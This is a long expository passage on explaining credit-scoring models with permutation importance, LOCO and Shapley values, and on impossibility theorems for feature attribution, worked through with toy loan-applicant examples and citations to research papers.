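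These experiments check an explanation against the function that generated the data, but a denied applicant needs an explanation of the model that scored him. The forests did respond to x₂ in the empty corners, so a positive importance for x₂ was true of them. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the average squared change in the score under marginal replacement is zero if and only if the model does not depend on the input. Permutation is therefore a valid test of whether the model depends on an input, but the size of the measured importance can come mostly from records that no applicant has, where another network trained on the same data might respond differently.

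Borgonovo and colleagues also repeated the ten-input test and found a milder effect in neural networks. Permutation inflated the importance of the correlated inputs in the forests, but in the networks their importance stayed close to what it was when the inputs were independent. The networks predicted new data almost perfectly, and the true function was a simple sum, which is probably easier to extrapolate than a real credit risk. Still, the two sets of results suggest that how much permutation distorts importance depends on the network and how well it has learned the function.

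Borgonovo and colleagues nevertheless treat conditional replacement as the ground truth, so they count the networks' values as wrong. By that standard, the importance of each correlated input should fall from 0.1667 to 0.0332 as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. But the input's coefficient is 1 at both correlations, and marginal replacement gives 0.1667 even when applied to the true function, where no extrapolation is needed. Most of the gap in this test therefore arises because the two methods measure different quantities, and only some of it is error.

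Borgonovo and colleagues' analysis of Boston house prices, a dataset with 506 records and 13 inputs, gives a clearer example of extrapolation. They fitted a linear regression that also included products of pairs of inputs. Shuffling the input ZN, a measure of residential zoning, raised the average squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices is only about 84, so the model with one shuffled input did far worse than guessing the average price every time. When they used conditional replacement, which keeps the replacement values consistent with the other inputs, the increase was only 0.72. A neural network trained on the same data was much less affected. Shuffling made its most important inputs look several times more important than conditional replacement did, but both methods put the same inputs at the top.

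Hooker and Mentch give another real example, a forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs. Permutation ranked temperature as important, but when they shuffled temperature and retrained the forest, its rank fell sharply. The drop may be due to extrapolation, or to the retrained forest using other inputs that carry the same information as temperature. Without knowing the true function, we can't tell how much each contributed.

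### Removing inputs in groups

All the remedies require extra work. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019), the final version of the permutation paper, states in its subtitle that variable importance "requires at least one more model".

To check for shared importance, Hooker and Mentch recommend removing pairs of inputs together and retraining, which is the most reliable method they know of. In model A, dropping both balance and utilisation raises the average squared error by 3.8, ten times the sum of the increases from dropping each one separately (0.38). No combination of single removals would reveal this. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) makes the same criticism of LOCO, which measures only what each input adds to the others and misses how useful the group is as a whole.

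Some groups are obvious from the field definitions, such as Sudjianto and Burakov's block of balance, limit and utilisation. Other groups require a judgement about how much correlation is too much. Checking every pair also takes a lot of computation, because each pair needs its own retrained model, and the 19 characteristics in the Federal Reserve's scorecards form 171 pairs. Removing pairs would also miss information shared among three or more inputs.

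Ablating inputs as a group doesn't show which of them the model uses. Setting both inputs to the mean lowers the applicant's score by 3 points in models A, B and C. The lender could truthfully tell him that his revolving debt accounts for the whole gap between him and an average borrower, but would have no basis for naming utilisation in particular. That may be enough for an applicant, since paying down the debt usually lowers both inputs, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses a particular field.

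Groups of inputs can still overlap. If delinquencies and revolving debt both indicate financial stress, removing the revolving-debt group leaves part of its information in the delinquency group. Replacing the revolving-debt group with average values can also produce an unlikely record, because the delinquencies stay unchanged.

### Keeping the replacement realistic

Conditional permutation is designed to address the extrapolation problem by replacing each person's value with one typical of people with similar remaining inputs, rather than one drawn from anyone in the dataset. Hooker and Mentch credit Strobl and colleagues with proposing it for random forests in 2008. Ordinary permutation can mark unimportant inputs as important when they are correlated with others, so Chamma, Engemann and Thirion developed a conditional version for any type of model, including deep networks, in *Statistically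 Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*.

The version by Borgonovo and colleagues shows what such a method has to do:

1. Convert each input to a normal scale by rank, so that a borrower with the median balance gets 0.
2. Predict the chosen input from all the others, and record how far each person's value is from the prediction.
3. Shuffle these differences among people, and add them to the predictions.
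4. Convert the results back to the original units.

For model A's applicant, most replacement balances are then between 0.9 and 1.8, and few are anywhere near 0.

Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new records have the same distribution as the real ones if a Gaussian copula describes the inputs, meaning that the inputs are jointly normal once each is put on a normal scale. Credit files can easily violate this assumption. For example, the shuffling doesn't prevent the count of accounts 90 days past due from exceeding the count for 60 days.

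The estimate can also depend heavily on the method used to generate replacements. In the Boston regression, the procedure above reduced the importance of the zoning input from 220 to 0.72. Borgonovo and colleagues then used the same conversion to a normal scale with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the inputs designed to preserve their correlations, and got an importance of 54. That is 75 times the other estimate, even though both methods are designed to produce realistic replacements and have a guarantee under the same assumption.

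Even a perfect conditional method would not recover the importance that overlapping inputs share. It would give model A's applicant conditional drops of 0.15 and 0.15, and each duplicate delinquency indicator a drop of zero. Hooker and Mentch tried four alternatives that combined conditional replacement, removal and retraining in different ways, and all four reduced the importance of correlated inputs relative to their coefficients.

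### Correcting LOCO for correlation

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, treat this reduction as a bias to correct. Their decorrelated LOCO is the value LOCO would have if the input were independent of the others. For model A, it is 1 for each input instead of 0.19. For model B, it is 4 for balance instead of 0.76, and still 0 for utilisation. These values reflect the coefficients and do not shrink as the correlation rises.

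Verdinelli and Wasserman say that their method removes the correlation from the quantity being estimated but gives wider confidence intervals. Estimating the separate effect of balance requires data on people whose balance differs from what their utilisation would predict, and a correlation of 0.9 leaves only 19 percent of the variance in balance for this purpose. Their later paper, *Feature Importance* (2023), considers an input that is perfectly correlated with the others. The confidence interval is then infinitely wide, and they conclude that the input's importance can't be estimated. They consider this sensible, whereas ordinary LOCO would give an importance of zero, which looks like a finding.

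Borgonovo and colleagues prove that if a model predicts perfectly and the measure is squared error, ordinary permutation importance is exactly twice the decorrelated LOCO value. Permutation runs the model on unusual records, and the model always returns a number, even where it has learned nothing. Verdinelli and Wasserman instead try to estimate the decorrelated value from the data, so their interval is wide when such records are scarce.

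That difference matters most for the duplicate delinquency indicators. Data on past borrowers can't determine how much each indicator contributes to default, because the two always have the same value. A lender can still find out which indicator its current network uses by changing one at a time, but this creates records that no borrower could have.

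## Dividing a score among correlated inputs with Shapley values

Removing inputs one at a time can leave most of a score unassigned, as it did with conditional replacement under model A. Shapley values assign the rest too, because they also count what each input adds when the other is missing. In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024), of the US lender Capital One, ranks them among the most popular tools for explaining machine learning models.

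### Averaging over orders

We start with no inputs and add them one at a time. The value function, as game theorists call it, gives the score v(S) that we assign to the applicant when only the inputs in the set S are present. With two inputs, v has four values: for neither input, for balance alone, for utilisation alone and for both.

If balance comes first, it contributes v(balance) − v(neither). If it comes second, it contributes v(both) − v(utilisation). Its Shapley value φ is the average of the two:

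φ(balance) = ½ [v(balance) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(utilisation)]

The formula for utilisation is the same with the names swapped. When we add the two formulas, the single-input terms cancel and leave v(both) − v(neither), so the two values always sum to the whole gap.

With M inputs there are M! possible orders. What input i contributes depends only on which inputs came before it, so the general formula is a sum over sets:

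φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the fraction of input orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 to divide a payoff among cooperating players. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties together have a majority, so whatever order the parties join a coalition in, the second to join completes the majority. Each party is second in a third of the possible orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/3, including the party with 2 seats.

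Shapley proved that no other formula has all four of these properties:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to v(all inputs) − v(no inputs).
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- **Dummy:** an input that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if one value function is the sum of two others, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs.

The first three properties are intuitively desirable in an explanation, but additivity is harder to justify. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes a game theory textbook that calls additivity "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

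All four properties concern v, and none determines how to get v from a scoring model, which needs a number in every field. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) concludes that the uniqueness theorem can't settle which method to use. Each way of filling in the absent inputs gives a different value function, with its own unique Shapley values.

### Two value functions for one applicant

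The two most common choices are the marginal and conditional replacements used for ablation. Both models have an average score of 0, so v(neither) is 0 in every row for the applicant at (1.5, 1.5).

| Model and replacement | v(neither) | v(balance) | v(utilisation) | v(both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, marginal | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| A, conditional | 0 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 3 |
| B, marginal | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
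| B, conditional | 0 | 3 | 2.70 | 3 |

For model A, marginal replacement gives balance a Shapley value of ½ × 1.5 + ½ × (3 − 1.5) = 1.5. Conditional replacement gives ½ × 2.85 + ½ × (3 − 2.85), which is also 1.5. Utilisation gets 1.5 under both methods, because the model and the applicant's record are symmetric in the two inputs.

For model B, the marginal values are:

- balance: ½ × 3 + ½ × (3 − 0) = 3
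- utilisation: ½ × 0 + ½ × (3 − 3) = 0

The conditional values are:

- balance: ½ × 3 + ½ × (3 − 2.70) = 1.65
- utilisation: ½ × 2.70 + ½ × (3 − 3) = 1.35

So utilisation gets 45 percent of the score, even though model B never uses it. All of this credit comes from the order in which utilisation is added first. At that point the applicant's balance is unknown, and his high utilisation suggests that it is high.

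Rozenfeld derives the general result for a linear model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ with standardised inputs and correlation ρ. The conditional value of the second input is

φ₂ = β₂x₂ + (ρ/2)(β₁x₂ − β₂x₁)

The first term is the marginal value, and the second adjusts for correlation. If the model ignores x₂ and the applicant has the same value for both inputs, x₂ still receives ρ/2 of the score. This share approaches half as the correlation ρ approaches 1.

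Lenders can easily confuse the two versions. The paper that introduced SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, defined the values with conditional replacement. Because conditional replacement is hard to compute, the software approximated it with marginal replacement. Some researchers then tried to improve the approximation, while others argued that marginal replacement was already the right quantity.

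### The case for marginal values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal version by distinguishing a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. Financial stress may raise both a borrower's real balance and utilisation. But the model computes the score from the numbers, and anyone with access to the model can change one number and leave the rest alone. To find the effect of setting some inputs to the applicant's values, we should therefore use marginal replacement, which draws the other inputs as they occur in the population, without adjusting them to match the ones we set.

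The argument relies only on the fact that inputs cause the output, which is certain for a computer program, so it doesn't require a theory of how balance and utilisation affect each other in the world.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the problem with conditional Shapley values using a model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂, where both are 0 or 1 and always equal. For a person with two 1s, the output is 0.5 above average, and conditional values give each input 0.25. They also ran tests on linear models, taking the correct attribution of an input to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Marginal values came closer to this than conditional values did, but it is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the tests illustrate the argument but can't confirm it.

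Sundararajan and Najmi found the same behaviour in a model trained on real data from 442 patients to predict the progression of diabetes. The fitted model used only three of ten inputs, but conditional Shapley values gave credit to the other seven. The dummy property still holds because it concerns the value function, so an input that the model ignores isn't a dummy if knowing it changes the expected score.

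Conditional values can also reverse the apparent direction of an effect, which matters for lenders that constrain their networks to be monotonic. In another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the score is 100x + y and the three possible records (x, y) are equally common: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). For someone with x = 1, raising y from 0 to 1 raises the score from 100 to 101. But the conditional value of y falls from about 16 to about −8, because the only low-scoring record, (0, 1), has y = 1. A consumer who saw both explanations would think that a higher y had lowered the score.

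### The case for conditional values

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, start from the premise that v(S) should be our best estimate of the applicant's score when we know only the inputs in S. Under squared error, this is the conditional average. Marginal replacement ignores relevant information because it treats the balance as average even when we know that utilisation is 1.5. Aas and colleagues warn that this can produce very wrong explanations even for a linear model.

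They report that their method comes closer to the "true" Shapley values than the usual software does. They define the true values as the conditional ones, so this is evidence that the method estimates conditional values well, but it doesn't establish which version of Shapley values a lender should use.

Frye and colleagues add that marginal replacement evaluates the model on impossible records. In the example, it combines the applicant's balance of 1.5 with the utilisation of random borrowers. In about 70 percent of the resulting records, utilisation falls outside the range that contains 95 percent of real borrowers with that balance.

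This can distort an explanation even when every calculation is correct. Suppose model B also subtracted 2 points whenever balance exceeded utilisation by more than 1.5. This rule would affect only about 4 applicants in 10,000. But half of all borrowers have below-average utilisation, so half of the records that pair the applicant's balance with a random borrower's utilisation would trigger it. Marginal values would give utilisation about 0.5 of his 3 points. That attribution is not false, since the function does depend on utilisation, but it reflects a rule that almost never affects a real decision.

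Someone could exploit the same weakness to hide discrimination. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on realistic records but behave differently on the unrealistic ones that the SHAP software generates, so the explanations make the models look fair.

Conditional values also help an auditor who suspects that a model uses a substitute for a prohibited characteristic. The marginal value of an excluded input is always zero, but its conditional value is usually nonzero if other inputs carry the same information. Chen and colleagues, who proposed the distinction between explanations true to the model and true to the data, consider this a real use but note that simpler methods, such as correlation analysis, can also find substitutes.

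### What conditional values can hide

If correlation can create credit for an unused input, it can also remove credit from one that the model uses. Take another applicant to model A, with a balance of 0.45 and a utilisation of 1.45. His score is 1.9. Given his balance alone, the expected score is 1.9 × 0.45 = 0.855, and given his utilisation alone it is 1.9 × 1.45 = 2.755. The conditional value of balance is

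½ × 0.855 + ½ × (1.9 − 2.755) = 0

His balance is above average and raises his score by 0.45, but it gets no credit because it is much lower than we would expect from his utilisation. About 1 applicant in 40 has a balance and utilisation at least this far apart, so the case is unusual but plausible.

Conditional values also depend on which fields the analyst chooses to list. Kumar and colleagues prove this for a redundant input. Suppose the lender's file stores utilisation twice and the analyst includes both copies. By their formulas, the conditional value of balance in model A falls from 1.5 to 1.05, and each copy of utilisation gets 0.975. Together the copies account for 1.95 of the 3 points, although no applicant's score has changed. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same function could disagree for this reason.

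Aas and colleagues propose combining the Shapley values of dependent inputs into one value per group. In the example, revolving debt would get a value of 3 under both models and both kinds of replacement. This group value, like the result of ablating the group, would not show whether the model uses utilisation.

### Comparing with one record

A third option is to fill in absent inputs from a single reference record r. The value function becomes v(S) = f(x_S, r for the rest), which takes one run of the model. With the average person (0, 0) as the reference, this gives the same results as marginal replacement for models A and B. In general, marginal values are the average of the single-reference values over many records drawn from the population.

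Sundararajan and Najmi prefer this version. They prove that it is the only one that satisfies a list of properties about the model itself. For example, unused inputs get zero, and if the model's score rises monotonically with an input, increasing that input never lowers its Shapley value. They also like that the user can choose the reference record. For a rejected loan applicant, the record could match him on everything he can't change, such as age, so that only inputs he can change receive credit.

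That choice makes the explanation more useful as advice but less informative about the model. If the reference record has the same age as the applicant, age gets a Shapley value of zero, however heavily the model weighs it. Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactuals focused on what people can change may hide what decided the case, and the same is true here. The choice of reference record can also change the main reason given for a denial, as it did in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulations.

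The method still produces unrealistic records, because it mixes the applicant's values with someone else's. Even with the reference fixed, requiring other reasonable properties leads to other ways of dividing the score. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the Shapley method with integrated gradients, which moves all the inputs together in small steps from the reference to the applicant and adds up each one's effect along the way. For the function (x₁ + x₂)³, with an applicant at (5, 1) and a reference at (0, 0), the total to divide is 216. The Shapley method assigns 170 to x₁ and 46 to x₂, while integrated gradients assigns 180 and 36, in proportion to the values 5 and 1.

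### Adding causal knowledge

Both main versions ignore which inputs affect which others. Frye and colleagues proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If balance affects utilisation, then balance always comes first and also gets credit for its effect on the score through utilisation. Heskes and colleagues, in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), keep all the orders but change the value function. Their v(S) is the expected score if someone set the real-world characteristics in S to the applicant's values and the characteristics they affect changed accordingly.

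Under the second approach, the split depends heavily on the direction of causation. If balance drives utilisation, setting balance to 1.5 also raises expected utilisation to 1.35, but setting utilisation leaves balance at its average. For model A, v(balance) is then 2.85 and v(utilisation) only 1.5, so balance gets 2.175 and utilisation 0.825. If a hidden common cause such as financial stress produces the whole correlation, setting one input doesn't move the other, and the result is the same as with marginal replacement.

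| Version | A: balance | A: utilisation | B: balance | B: utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, or reference record (0, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 1.35 |
| Asymmetric, balance first | 2.85 | 0.15 | 3 | 0 |
| Asymmetric, utilisation first | 0.15 | 2.85 | 0.30 | 2.70 |
| Causal, balance drives utilisation | 2.175 | 0.825 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal, utilisation drives balance | 0.825 | 2.175 | 1.65 | 1.35 |

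Depending on the version, the input that model B never reads gets anything from 0 to 90 percent of the score.

These methods suit someone who wants to know how a real change would affect the score, since a borrower who pays down his balance usually lowers his utilisation too. However, they require a causal diagram. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of 24 algorithms for Shapley values, reject causal versions for most practical work because the diagram is rarely known. Kumar and colleagues consider sensitivity to such assumptions a serious limitation.

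Rozenfeld replies that leaving out the diagram doesn't avoid the assumptions. He shows that, for two inputs, the conditional values are the average of the results for the two opposite directions of causation. In the table, the two asymmetric rows for model B average 1.65 for balance and 1.35 for utilisation, the same as its conditional values. He concludes that conditional values treat correlation as causation in both directions at once, and that nobody should use them when inputs are correlated.

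This is a good reason not to present a conditional value as the effect of an input. It's less convincing against Aas and colleagues, who want v(S) to be the best estimate from partial information, which requires no causal claim. Rozenfeld considers the drawbacks of marginal values only practical, since they come from sparse data and poor extrapolation. Those problems can be large for a neural network trained on overlapping credit inputs.

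The disagreement continues. In 2025, Beechey and colleagues still listed marginal and conditional replacement as two common approaches, and the full title of *cc-Shapley* (2026) says that measuring the importance of several inputs together "Needs Causal Context".

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues, who introduced this distinction, recommend marginal values when an explanation should be true to the model and conditional values when it should be true to the data. They illustrate each purpose with an experiment.

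For the first, they used data from LendingClub, an online lending platform, and trained a logistic regression to predict default. This model is linear in the log-odds and is not a neural network. They ranked each applicant's inputs by marginal and by conditional Shapley value. Starting at the top of each ranking, they replaced up to ten inputs with their population means, one after another, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default after each replacement. The predicted risk should fall faster when the ranking comes from a better explanation.

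The marginal ranking lowered it much faster. Chen and colleagues show the difference in a graph but give no figures. They conclude that a denied applicant needs marginal values, because changing an input that the model doesn't use can't affect the decision.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment adds little support for it. In a linear model, setting an input to its mean changes the log-odds by the coefficient times the distance from the mean. That is the input's marginal Shapley value, so ranking inputs by marginal value was bound to perform best on any data. The test also changes each input while holding the others fixed, which borrowers often can't do. A test that moved correlated inputs together could have favoured a different ranking.

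In the second experiment, on scientific discovery, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values identified more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they also gave credit to genes that the model had dropped.

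However, another linear model, which spreads its weights across correlated genes, did about as well with marginal Shapley values. Fitting it took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours. Even for someone who wants to learn about the data, switching to such a model may therefore be more practical than estimating conditional values.

Most credit explanations have the first purpose, because a statement of why this lender's model refused this applicant is a claim about which inputs the model's output depends on. For models A and B, only marginal Shapley values get this right. Unrealistic records remain a problem, though, because an explanation of a trained network can be true to the model and still depend mainly on how the model scores borrowers who don't exist.

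### Estimating the values

An exact calculation needs v(S) for every set of inputs. The 19 characteristics in the Federal Reserve's scorecards form 2¹⁹, or 524,288, sets, so analysts usually use a random sample of them. Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, point out that two runs on the same applicant can then rank the inputs differently. A lender could therefore send the applicant different reasons depending on which sets were sampled.

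Their remedy is to also estimate the Shapley values of a simple approximation to the model, using the same sampled sets. The exact values for the approximation are known or easier to compute, so they can use its sampling error to roughly estimate the error in the main estimate and subtract it. They tested the method on one simulated and four public datasets, including German credit records, repeating each estimate 50 times. In some cases it reduced the variance by as much as 90 percent. The method also works for correlated inputs if the analyst assumes they are jointly normal when filling in missing values.

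Sampling more sets reduces this kind of error, but it can't remove the error in conditional values that comes from estimating how the inputs depend on each other. The obvious estimate is the average score of past borrowers who match the applicant on the inputs in S. When inputs are continuous, the applicant may be the only match. Sundararajan and Najmi show that every input then receives an equal share, whatever the model does. For model B, each share would be 1.5.

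Accepting near matches helps, but the analyst must decide how close a match must be. In the diabetes data, Sundararajan and Najmi tried two cutoffs, counting patients as matching on an input if their values were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, and the two cutoffs produced different attributions. Assuming a normal distribution makes the calculation easy but can cause large errors if the assumption is wrong.

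In their survey, Chen and colleagues favour training a second neural network, either to generate realistic values for the missing inputs or to predict the original model's score directly from incomplete records. They consider direct prediction simpler and more accurate, but acknowledge that all these estimates are hard to judge because the true conditional averages are unknown outside artificial examples. An applicant's explanation would then depend on two networks, and errors in the second could be mistaken for properties of the first.

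Marginal values avoid this step because the analyst can take replacement values straight from past records. But some shortcuts for neural networks cause other problems. Sundararajan and Najmi criticise Deep SHAP, which applies the Shapley formula layer by layer instead of to the whole network. For example, a network might compute the product of three inputs that all equal 1, with reference values of 0. If it multiplies the first two inputs together and then multiplies by the third, Deep SHAP assigns them ¼, ¼ and ½. If it multiplies the last two first, Deep SHAP assigns ½, ¼ and ¼. The function is the same either way, and applying the formula to the whole function gives each input ⅓.

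### Do Shapley values answer the applicant's question?

Kumar and colleagues' main objection is that Shapley values are poorly suited to the three purposes people want explanations for: being treated with respect, learning how to get a different result, and judging whether a model is acceptable. This objection would remain even if everyone agreed on a value function and could compute it exactly.

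People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another. The marginal and conditional versions explain why the score differs from the average score, which may not be what a rejected applicant wants to know. Using an approved applicant's record as the reference comes closer to that question, but the formula still averages over every order in which the inputs can be switched. Kumar and colleagues doubt that an average of many different comparisons is a sensible answer, since people pick out the comparisons that matter to them.

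They also show that a large Shapley value may be useless as advice. Suppose a higher score is better and a model with one standardised input, x, scores 2 − (x − 1)². The population average is 0, so for a person at x = 1, who scores 2, the input's Shapley value is 2. He already has the maximum score, but he might conclude from the Shapley value that raising x further would help. A monotonic constraint would rule out this particular mistake.

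Kumar and colleagues cite interviews and a survey in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP measures but still used it to decide whether a model was ready. They also cite a study that found no evidence that SHAP helped people tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

The replies mostly address other parts of the critique. Chen and colleagues answer the complaint that there are two incompatible versions of Shapley values by explaining what each is for. In a later survey, they add that correlated inputs cause the same trouble for other explanation methods and for ordinary regression coefficients. Rozenfeld answers the complaint about causal assumptions by calling the ability to include them a strength. The LendingClub experiment comes closest to testing whether the values help an applicant, but it covers only a linear model.

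The objection is hardest to answer for nonlinear models. Model A adds balance and utilisation, model C doubles the larger of the two, and a third model doubles the smaller. All three are monotonic and give the applicant at (1.5, 1.5) a score of 3. When he is compared with the average person, each model also gives Shapley values of 1.5 for balance and 1.5 for utilisation.

He might reasonably take this to mean that lowering his utilisation to the average would remove half of his 3 points. Under model A it would, and the lender would approve him with a score of 1.5. Under model C his score would stay at 3, and the lender would still deny him. Under the third model his score would fall to 0.

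## What has been proved impossible for attribution methods

Models that double the larger of balance and utilisation, double the smaller, or add the two can have identical Shapley values and still respond differently to the same change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods that are both complete and linear all have this problem. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's score and the average score, which is also called the efficiency property. Linear methods treat a model that is a sum of one-input functions as if each function stood alone. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

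### The same attribution for different behaviour

If a model has only one input, completeness alone determines that the attribution is the applicant's score minus the average score. Suppose utilisation is spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, and the applicant is at 50 percent. The table gives the scores of three models at five points, and each model's score changes linearly between neighbouring points.

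| Model | 0% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 100% | Attribution at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat near the applicant | −2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Rising near the applicant | −3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Falling near the applicant | −1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

All three models average 2, so utilisation gets 1 point under each. But if the applicant pays his utilisation down to 40 percent, his score stays at 3 under the first model, falls to 2 under the second and rises to 4 under the third.

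The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution value, one can bend the function elsewhere until the average produces that value. A flat model and a rising one can therefore have the same attribution, and someone who sees only the attribution has to give the same answer for both. In the worst case, their chances of recognising the flat model and of recognising the rising one add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss.

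The theorem's two main assumptions are that some of the reference records lie outside the neighbourhood in question and that the model comes from a class rich enough to contain these bent functions. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and for them the attribution shows how the score responds.

A monotonic constraint rules out only the falling model. The construction still works with functions that never fall, as long as there are borrowers on both sides of the neighbourhood. A lender with a monotonic network knows from the constraint that lower utilisation can't hurt, but the attribution still doesn't show whether a modest reduction would help.

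An attribution of zero doesn't prove that a model ignores an input either. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) constructs functions on small grids that depend on an input whose aggregate SHAP value is zero. It proposes a safer check that also computes the values on records outside the data.

### Useful advice that has to jump

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some continuous models, no attribution can be both recourse sensitive and continuous. Recourse sensitivity means that whenever a person could get a good enough result with a change of limited size, the attribution points towards such a change. Continuity means that nearly identical applicants get nearly identical explanations.

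The proof's example is f(x) = x² and a person who wants a higher output. Far enough to the right of zero he has to move right, far enough to the left he has to move left, and near zero either direction works. The attribution must be negative on the left and positive on the right, so if it is continuous, it equals zero somewhere in the middle. At that point he could still raise the output, but the attribution doesn't indicate which way to move.

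The same conflict can arise in a monotonic model. Suppose model D doubles the smaller of balance and utilisation, and applicants can move a straight-line distance of at most 0.5. An applicant at (1.5, 1.5) can reach the cutoff by lowering either input alone. An applicant at (1.5, 1.6) has to lower balance, and one at (1.6, 1.5) has to lower utilisation. Any useful explanation must therefore switch abruptly between the two inputs.

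Fokkema and colleagues also prove that the conflict disappears for approval decisions if the set of approved records is convex, meaning that every record on the straight line between two approved records is also approved. The nearest approved record then changes continuously with the applicant's record. Models A, B and C satisfy this condition. Model D does not, because it approves (0, 3) and (3, 0) but denies (1.5, 1.5), which is halfway between them.

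The abrupt switch accurately describes model D, so an auditor shouldn't treat different reasons for similar applicants as proof of an error. Fokkema and colleagues would sooner give up continuity than recourse, and suggest giving people a set of possible changes instead of one.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that a similar conflict arises across models rather than across applicants. Suppose one model scores 1.1 × balance + 0.9 × utilisation and another swaps the weights. If the inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the two scores have a correlation of 0.999, but any single ranking that puts one input first is wrong about one of the models. A lender who retrains the model may have to accept a ranking that changes, one that is sometimes wrong, or a tie. The result doesn't rule out a correct ranking for the particular model that scored an applicant.

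### Approximations that fail elsewhere

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight common methods all fit a linear function to the model's output around a record. These include integrated gradients, a version of SHAP, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the scores of altered copies of the record. The methods differ in which altered records they use and how they measure the error of the fit.

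Let d be the largest error that the best linear approximation to the model makes on any record. Han and colleagues prove that, however well a linear explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood of a record, its largest error is at least d in some other neighbourhood. They find a record where the explanation is off by at least d and choose a neighbourhood that contains it.

In the flat model from the table, a constant score of 3 matches the model exactly from 40 percent utilisation upwards. The best single straight line over the whole range is off by up to 1.5, so d is 1.5. The constant score is off by 5 at zero utilisation.

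This result is weaker than the previous two. The second neighbourhood may be far from anything the applicant cares about, and if the model is linear, d is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. The result matters more for comparing methods. In Han and colleagues' tests, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients did best when the test replaced inputs with zero, while plain gradients did best when it added small random changes. A researcher can therefore largely decide which method does best by choosing the test.

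A small error also doesn't guarantee that an approximation uses the right inputs. Model B ignores utilisation but still closely approximates model A for most real borrowers.

### Inputs that cancel noise

An attribution can also describe the model correctly and still mislead people about the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) shows this with suppressor variables, inputs that have no statistical relation to the outcome but improve the prediction because the model uses them to remove noise from another input.

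Their simplest example has only two inputs and can be adapted to credit. Suppose default depends on financial stress, y, which the lender can't observe. The recorded balance is x₁ = y + x₂, where x₂ is the time since the borrower's last payment, because balances build up between payments. Stress and payment timing are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best model scores x₁ − x₂, which equals y exactly, even though balance alone can account for only half the variance of y and timing alone for none of it.

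Suppose an applicant with y = 1.5 has his balance recorded soon after a payment, so that x₂ = −2, x₁ = −0.5 and his score is 1.5. Marginal Shapley values attribute −0.5 to balance and 2 to timing. If the cutoff is 1, he is denied, and by these values the main reason is that he had paid recently.

That is true of the model. Setting x₂ to its average and leaving x₁ unchanged would lower the score to −0.5, and the lender would approve him. But people who have just paid default no more often than anyone else, so he would be wrong to conclude that a recent payment signals risk. Waiting wouldn't help him either, because a later record would raise x₁ and x₂ by the same amount. Conditional Shapley values don't solve the problem, since they still attribute 0.875 to timing and 0.625 to balance.

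Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should give importance only to inputs statistically associated with the outcome. They list Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients, permutation importance and counterfactuals among the methods that fail this test. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the formulas for a two-input linear case. Checking an explanation by removing inputs doesn't expose the problem, because removing a suppressor does make the predictions worse. The model in the example is linear, so a readable scorecard can have the same problem.

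Some methods pass, including Pattern, which relates a linear model's output to each input separately and so gives timing a score of zero. For the same reason, it would give utilisation a nonzero score under model B, which does not use utilisation. No single number for timing can show both that the model uses it and that it is unrelated to default.

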